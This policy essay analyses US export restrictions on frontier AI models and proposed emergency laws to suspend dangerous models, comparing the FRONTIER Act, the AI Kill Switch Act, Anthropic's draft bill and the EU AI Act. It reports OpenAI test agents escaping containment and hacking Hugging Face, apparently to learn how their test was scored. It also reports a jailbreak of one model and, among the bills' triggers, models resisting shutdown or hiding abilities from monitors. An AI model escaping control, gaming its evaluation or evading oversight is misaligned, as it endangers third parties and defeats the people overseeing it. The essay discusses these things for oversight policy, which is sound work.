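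Protecting allies can also protect Americans. In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, including to the American drug maker Merck. If a defender in Kyiv had found the weakness first, it would have saved Merck a great deal of money.

A government can favour its citizens without ignoring foreigners' losses. In the earlier invented example, officials who ignored the half of the cost that fell on foreigners would act at a threshold of 2% instead of 4%. If they gave foreigners' losses half the weight of Americans' losses, the threshold would be 3%. The right weight is open to argument, but officials who never state one have probably given foreigners' losses no weight at all.

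### Do restrictions drive allies to other models?

A practical objection to restricting allies' access is that they will build their own models or turn to Chinese ones. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy outlet, argues that every unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes governments and companies towards Chinese models that are cheap, easy to use and close to the frontier. Open-weight models also have the advantage that no government can switch off a downloaded copy.

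The money that governments have committed since June is weaker evidence of a reaction to the order than its timing suggests. On 16 June, four days after the order, the British minister told the Lords of £1.6 billion for domestic AI, made up of £500 million for AI companies and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan. A government cannot put together such a programme in four days, so ministers must have planned it before the order. The European Commission's technological sovereignty package also takes months to draft. RUSI reports that British defence companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" at about the same time. They may have hurried their announcement because of the order, but their talks had probably begun earlier.

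The order did give a stronger argument to people who already wanted such spending. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the US would restrict access again and that Britain should not rely on Chinese models either. He proposed training a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised only to reply. A model at that price could handle many ordinary tasks in a hospital or a ministry, but it would not replace Mythos 5 for finding software flaws.

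The turn to Chinese models also began before June. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen. IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a cybersecurity executive as saying that the Chinese company 360 Security Technology had just launched a platform that "mirrors Mythos". One executive's description does not show that any customer changed supplier.

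None of these decisions shows a government giving up an American model because of the order. An eighteen-day interruption may be too short to have that effect, but longer ones have had it. In 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952, and the US resumed cooperation in 1958. The ban was not the only cause, because Britain also wanted a bomb for prestige. But the US did not stop the British programme, and it lost its influence over it for more than a decade.

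### Does shared access lead to leaks?

The same history supports the other side, because a loyal ally can still employ someone disloyal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

Nobody has published proof of this year's suspicions about the South Korean telecom or about China-linked use of Mythos. In *Locked Down*, Leicht lists questions that security officials can fairly ask a developer with many customers: whether a customer could copy the model by distillation, whether someone will find a jailbreak, and whether a thief could steal the model if it runs in a foreign data centre.

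If a spy gets into a foreign bank's account, Anthropic can close the account, and the spy gets some answers but not the model. The loss is permanent if a spy steals the weights from a data centre. Allied governments that ask for hosted access are therefore asking the US to take much less risk than if they asked to run the model on their own machines.

Refusing access to allies would not remove the worst risk, which is that a hostile state steals a model. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to prevent this, according to Butcher. The models are stored mainly on the companies' own servers, so a government worried about theft should first make developers secure the models, and only then decide whether giving access to a few dozen vetted foreign organisations adds much danger.

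Foreign and American partners both add some risk, and a careless American bank adds more than a careful Japanese one. Officials would do better to judge each organisation's security, staff and ownership directly than to use its nationality as a substitute.

### What China and Britain have proposed

Countries that turn to China may face restrictions there too. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public, and developers could get simplified licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said companies could still export most AI technology freely. ChinaTalk reports that until the list is final,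 companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The Chinese draft would restrict the export of models but leave remote use alone, whereas Lutnick's June order restricted foreigners' remote use of a model that stayed on American servers. The Chinese government also published its draft before acting, which gives foreign customers time to prepare. But a ministry that licenses each new open-source export could one day refuse one. Foreign users would keep the copies they had, but those copies would slowly become outdated.

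The British government wants an international agreement instead. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham plans to pursue it in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, which includes the US, China, India and Japan.

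The independent checks could matter most to allies. If the US agreed to them, a British or Japanese institute would have a stronger claim to test an American model. But Burnham has only proposed the compact, and its announced aims do not include access to models or notice before a suspension. Butcher also reports that Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Britain's own institute tests models only when companies volunteer them, and the minister did not take up a request in the Lords to give it legal power to delay a launch. The EU, though, has a statute that lets it demand access.

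### Testing, notice and exemptions

**Joint testing** would help most with disputes over evidence. Suppose British and American testers had both received Amazon's technique on 12 June and run it separately on Fable 5 and its rivals. If they agreed that the flaw was serious, other governments would have had good reason to believe the finding and could have warned their own hospitals and banks. If they disagreed, US officials could still have acted, but would have known that the case was weaker than it seemed. The testers could work at the same time, so a joint test need not take longer than an American one. Sharing a dangerous technique creates another chance of a leak, though the British institute already handles such material routinely.

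**Advance notice** would reduce the damage from a restriction without changing whether officials impose one. With two days' warning, a hospital could move its work to another model and check that nothing broke. But public notice would also tell attackers how long they had before the cutoff. When a flaw is new and serious, US officials could warn allied governments in confidence and leave them to prepare the most important users. Even a few hours would have been longer than Anthropic's own notice, which the company says was 90 minutes.

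**An allied exemption** would help defenders most but is the hardest option to design. It would have been unworkable for Fable 5, which was open to anyone, but fairly simple for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had chosen. Lutnick could have added the foreign users of Mythos 5 to the list of 26 June, provided they met the same security conditions as the American users.

An exemption by country would also divide countries with access from those without, and Chatham House warns that a scheme for selected countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between the two groups. Brazil or Kenya could reasonably object if a hospital in Lyon were protected and their own hospitals were not. It would be fairer to publish conditions that an organisation in any country could try to meet, although officials could still exclude countries whose governments might force an organisation to hand over its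 access.

Giving allies a veto would go too far. If the British government could block an American suspension, it could keep a dangerous model available in the United States. Americans would then be subject to a decision by a government they didn't elect, which is what allies object to now.

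## What would a statutory emergency power look like?

A good emergency law would let officials suspend a dangerous AI model within hours, require them to explain why, and end the suspension automatically unless they proved their case. No US statute does this for AI, and in June Lutnick relied on an export statute. Two bills in Congress and a draft by Anthropic would create such a power, and the European Union (EU) already has a slower one. One of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, comes closest to a good design, but it would still let officials repeat the eighteen-day June order without publishing it or defending it in court.

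### Four designs and where they stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power after an incident. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

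Anthropic's draft bill would require officials to ask a federal court to block a model, rather than letting them suspend it themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

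None of these proposals had become law by early December. Semafor reported that a different Senate bill, still unpublished, was the only one with a chance of becoming law before 2027. Senator Ted Cruz, who helped write it, described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A law limited to those threats would not have applied to the June jailbreak or to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because both involved hacking.

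Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from the developer, and Article 92 lets it test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can then request changes to the model or its withdrawal from the EU market. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

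The Commission may soon use some of these powers for the first time. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
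| Trigger | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that "has occurred", such as a model resisting shutdown | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | A systemic risk, or a breach of the developer's duties |
| Standard of proof | Preliminary determination at first, "adequate evidence" at a hearing | The Secretary "determines" that an incident occurred | The court decides "without deference" to officials | "Serious and substantiated concern" for safety changes; "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal |
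| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | European Commission |
| Notice to the developer | Before the order, unless the risk is too urgent | None required | Through the court case | Normally at least 10 working days to respond |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit | No limit reported | No limit |
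| Review | Department hearing, then a court after a final order | Petition within 48 hours; court petition within 60 days | A court decides from the start | EU courts |
| Disclosure | Congress within 3 days; the public sees final orders | Report to Congress with no deadline; notice to users | Court filings, unless sealed | No duty to publish in Article 93 |

### Acting on a risk or after an incident

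The FRONTIER Act lets officials intervene before anyone suffers harm. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve a single incident in which a model helps someone make or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes control. The bill sets no minimum probability, so one Secretary could treat a 4% chance of disaster as material while the next could insist on 40%. If legislators want to set the threshold themselves, they will have to write a clearer limit.

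Homeland Security could act under the AI Kill Switch Act only after an incident, but some kinds of incident would count even if nobody was hurt. These include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. A travel assistant that secretly favoured one hotel chain might qualify, although officials could order only a "proportionate" response.

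The bill gives much less protection against people who misuse an obedient model. If a model obeys a criminal who asks for help planning an attack, officials might have to wait until at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million. The bill tells Homeland Security to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down or disable one of its abilities when there is "evidence of a credible risk". But officials' express power to order such steps begins only after an incident.

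European officials can consider a wider range of dangers than most American bills would cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that EU law covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and that the EU can designate smaller models if they pose a systemic risk. American bills mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control. Wider coverage makes sense for a power that begins with questions and testing, but a shorter list is better for a power that can shut down a product in an afternoon, because it gives officials fewer excuses to use it.

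### Should officials or a judge act first?

Two days before the June order, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous models, as Quartz (2026) reported. The company's later draft left the decision to a judge.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to make its own detailed case to a judge, separate from anything an outside evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how much an order restricting access would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider how much the public would suffer if the model stayed available.

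A judge told to weigh only the drawbacks of an order will tend to refuse it. This is a serious flaw in the draft, but a one-sentence change would fix it. The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developer they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the department would have weak evidence in court.

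Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement included in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model is "substantial" and needs protection against abuse. He also accepted that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the design to laws on workplace safety and dangerous chemicals.

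Mowshowitz replies that officials should take a model down first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters could be permanent. He adds that the workplace law already comes close to this. That law lets officials ask a judge for an immediate order without telling the employer, but the order lasts at most five days.

A reasonable compromise, modeled on the workplace law, would let officials suspend a model on their own authority for a few days, after which the suspension would end unless a judge extended it. Officials could then respond to a jailbreak on a Friday night without waiting for a court, but they would need a judge's approval to keep the model offline for weeks.

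### How long could an order last?

The FRONTIER Act lets officials issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on only a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding with facts and reasons.

Suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and bear the burden of showing that the evidence was adequate. If the Secretary issued no final order by 15 April, the provisional order would lapse. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts were materially different.

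The bill would require every order to state the criteria for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. These are good rules, and Lutnick followed nothing like them in June.

However, the bill leaves a large gap at the provisional stage, because a court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The June order lasted eighteen days, so under this bill it could have ended while still provisional, without review by a judge. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift any order, including a provisional one, but not provisional orders themselves. Congress would receive a copy of a provisional order within three days, but a hospital that had lost its tools might learn the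 official reasons only if the developer or a member of Congress released them.

The bill has a narrow exception for constitutional claims, which preserves only claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. A company that accepted that the law was constitutional but thought officials were punishing it for criticising them might have to wait for a final order. Congress should let a judge hear that claim at once, since an official with a grudge could do most of the damage within 45 days.

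The hearing clause requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for classified evidence. If an order rested on an intercepted message, officials would have to show the developer the message or leave it out of the decision. Congress could let officials give the developer an unclassified summary and show the original to a lawyer with security clearance.

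A company could reach a court sooner under the AI Kill Switch Act, because it could petition the D.C. Circuit immediately after Homeland Security issued an order. In other respects the company would have less protection. It would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not require officials to tell the company what would end it. Violating the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

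The European procedure is slower at the start because the Commission normally has to give a developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the developer soon afterwards. It can also open a "structured dialogue" and make the developer's promises legally binding. Binding promises would have been useful in June, because those Anthropic made to get its models back carried no penalties for breaking them.

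### The June jailbreak under each design

Homeland Security could not have used the AI Kill Switch Act in June. Amazon's researchers had tricked Fable 5 into answering, but the model had not resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had been hurt.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply because so much depends on what other models can do. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office has the wording "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic would have pointed to its finding that other models, including Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anyone can use those models, so the help was arguably already publicly available.

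The government would have had a good answer in a separate exclusion, which requires officials to ignore the risk from information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model". Kimi and its rivals are foundation models, meaning broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. Congress would have had no reason to limit the exclusion this way if it wanted officials to ignore whatever a rival model could supply, though a judge could accept either reading.

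Before it passes the bill, Congress should decide whether help from rival models counts as publicly available. If it does, officials will lose the power to suspend any of these models once two companies release equally dangerous ones. If it doesn't, officials can suspend one model, but attackers can switch to another. It would be better to keep the power and require the Secretary to state in the suspension order which other models have the same ability and what the government will do about them.

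Even on the government's reading, the flaws described in the Amazon report would probably not have met the bill's threshold for harm. Anthropic described them as minor, and a minor flaw is unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage. Officials would have needed evidence for their more alarming claim that the jailbreak unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5. A model that could produce another attack as costly as NotPetya would easily meet the threshold.

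The bill's procedure would have made the biggest difference. Before acting, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the flaw, or explain in writing why there was no time. That would have settled whether Anthropic refused to repair the model or refused only to withdraw it. The bill allows orders limited to particular uses or users, so he could have restricted only cybersecurity requests. He could also have suspended the models for Americans openly, without using a rule about foreigners.

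Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would probably have refused the government's request if its only evidence had been the Amazon report. To succeed, the government would have had to disprove Anthropic's test results or show evidence of a wider danger. That outcome suits Anthropic, which was offering the draft to legislators by September, about three months after the June order. Refusal might also have been right on the public evidence, but a judge who saw classified material could have decided differently.

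The European Commission had no enforcement powers over such models until August. If the jailbreak had come later, the Commission could have demanded Amazon's findings from Anthropic and tested the model. Those steps would have taken longer than a phone call. A withdrawal would have affected only the EU market, so attackers elsewhere could have kept using the model.

### Could officials go around the new law?

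A new emergency law would have little effect if officials could bypass it by sending another export control letter. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would therefore be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials tried another route, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

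The clause has a loophole because it covers only restrictions that officials base, entirely or in large part, on an imminent catastrophic risk. In June Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models. A future Secretary could do the same without mentioning catastrophe, and argue that section 8 did not apply. Officials would then face fewer limits when they claimed a smaller danger. Congress could close the loophole by extending the clause to any order that takes a model away from the general public because of what the model can do.

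It is less clear what Anthropic's draft would do. Stanciuc reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model, but Cimino said the draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". He may have meant controls on chips and on the transfer of model weights. If he meant letters like Lutnick's, the government could still repeat the June order, and officials would have no reason to use the draft's harder procedure.

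### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents that were supposed to stay in a closed environment. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the models involved in this and several similar incidents as unreleased.

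*The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to hacks by rogue models. But the bill might not cover the best-known hack, by OpenAI's agents, because it counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were being tested at the time.

Homeland Security could reply that the agents left the test when they attacked a real company. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI had lost control of this one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. If the models were unreleased, a court might also decide that the bill does not cover them, because it applies to companies that make "such technology" available to outside customers.

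An exclusion for testing is sensible, because researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to learn about it. A company that risked a shutdown whenever a model misbehaved in a simulation would test less. But the exclusion should not cover effects outside the simulation, even if a test caused them.

The FRONTIER Act is better suited to this case because it covers a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, and its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't exclude tests. The agents committed a cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, and both are among the kinds of conduct the bill lists. But nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the Secretary would have to show that the next escape could be far worse and that it was "present or impending" even after OpenAI had stopped the test. A narrow order would be easiest to defend, such as one that stopped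 OpenAI from running large groups of agents on hacking tests until someone had checked the isolation.

Anthropic's draft also lists a model escaping its developer's control as a ground for blocking it, with the same high threshold for harm. Hashim, who is otherwise critical of the draft, thinks it handles containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act does. But a judge would still have to find that a disaster was imminent, and would hear the case some time after the agents had escaped.

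Lawyers would have a similar argument about testing in Europe. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and some lawyers think this puts OpenAI's test beyond the Commission's reach. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and OpenAI's agents ended up in the real world, although the company never intended to test them there. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to deal with risks that arise from development as well as from use. That argument seems strong enough to justify an investigation, whatever the EU's courts decide about a fine.

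### Are the thresholds too high?

Critics of the American proposals say that a threshold of $1 billion or 50 victims would leave a great deal of harm unprevented. Suppose criminals used a jailbroken model to break into 10,000 small businesses and cost each of them $200,000. The total loss would be $2 billion, but the FRONTIER Act requires the loss to come from a "single incident", so officials would have to argue that the whole campaign was one incident.

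Cimino replied that Anthropic took its threshold from California law and that it is "probably time to re-evaluate" that number. Mowshowitz calls the thresholds a compromise between people who worry about AI and an industry that wanted them higher. He thinks the balance has shifted since the attack on Hugging Face gave everyone a real example.

A high threshold is useful because it limits which models officials can suspend. If $10 million in possible damage were enough, they could suspend almost any capable model, because ordinary software failures cost that much. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, officials can act before the damage occurs. They have to show a risk of it, and "imminent" may be harder to satisfy than "$1 billion".

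The FRONTIER Act's bigger fault is that it sets one threshold for every measure. The Secretary would need the same finding to make a company block one type of cyber request for a week as to shut the model down worldwide. A mild measure that does little damage if officials are wrong should require less proof. The AI Kill Switch Act has the start of a better system in its graduated steps, which range from slowing a model down, to disabling one ability, to a full shutdown. Congress could set a lower threshold for the mild steps and keep the $1 billion threshold for full suspension.

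Computing thresholds may also leave out dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise that number but not lower it. Training becomes more efficient each year, so a future model could be as dangerous as Mythos 5 and still fall below the threshold. In the June framework behind its draft bill, Anthropic (2026) suggested adding a threshold based on what a model can do. Officials would have to test models to apply it, but the tests would measure the danger more directly.

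### Would the power become routine?

Governments often find it hard to give up emergency powers. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could likewise renew a final order every 90 days without limit. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts, but the Secretary would also make that finding.

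The emergency powers over drugs and pesticides are more reassuring, since officials left them unused for years at a time. But those officials rarely needed them, because they also had ordinary powers to refuse or withdraw a product. The Commerce Secretary would have no ordinary power to keep a frontier model off the market. A Secretary worried about a moderately risky model would be tempted to call the risk imminent, because that would be the only way to act.

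Congress could reduce the temptation by creating milder powers for less urgent cases. It could also require a judge to approve any renewal after the first. By then officials would have had more than four months to gather evidence and could hardly claim that they had no time to go to court.

Threats are harder to control than orders. An official who can suspend a model may never have to, because a phone call threatening suspension will be enough. The exclusivity clause might cover such a call, since it applies to "any action" with the purpose of restricting a model, but a company that gives in to a threat seldom sues. The law could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a model and to include those requests in the twice-yearly report that the FRONTIER Act already requires. Congress would then at least know how often officials make such requests.

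### Who would do the work?

All of these designs need people who can test a frontier model quickly, and governments don't have many. According to Dean Ball, CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the June dispute. CISA would administer the AI Kill Switch Act and have 90 days to write rules for the whole industry, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

The FRONTIER Act would require the new Under Secretary for AI Security to write three sets of regulations within 180 days and to license and supervise the outside evaluators. Rep. Trahan's office mentions no funding for this work in its summary of the bill.

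The bill also gives the department an incentive to do less testing. The Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department has already published relevant methods. The department could therefore avoid assessments by never publishing any. Congress should set a deadline for publishing them.

When an agency is short of staff, the statute's default rule determines whether the company or the public is harmed. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's petition would fail after five days if CISA had nobody free to read it, and the model would stay shut down, whereas under the FRONTIER Act, the order would lapse after 45 days if the Commerce Department could not finish its work, and the model would become available again even if it was dangerous.

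The FRONTIER Act has the better default, because a government that shuts down a product should have to find the staff to justify it. But a dangerous model should not come back online because the department is short-staffed. Congress could let the department ask a judge for one short extension if the department showed what testing remained and when it would finish. Congress could also fund the testers with a fee on frontier developers, so that the department did not have to ask for money during an emergency.
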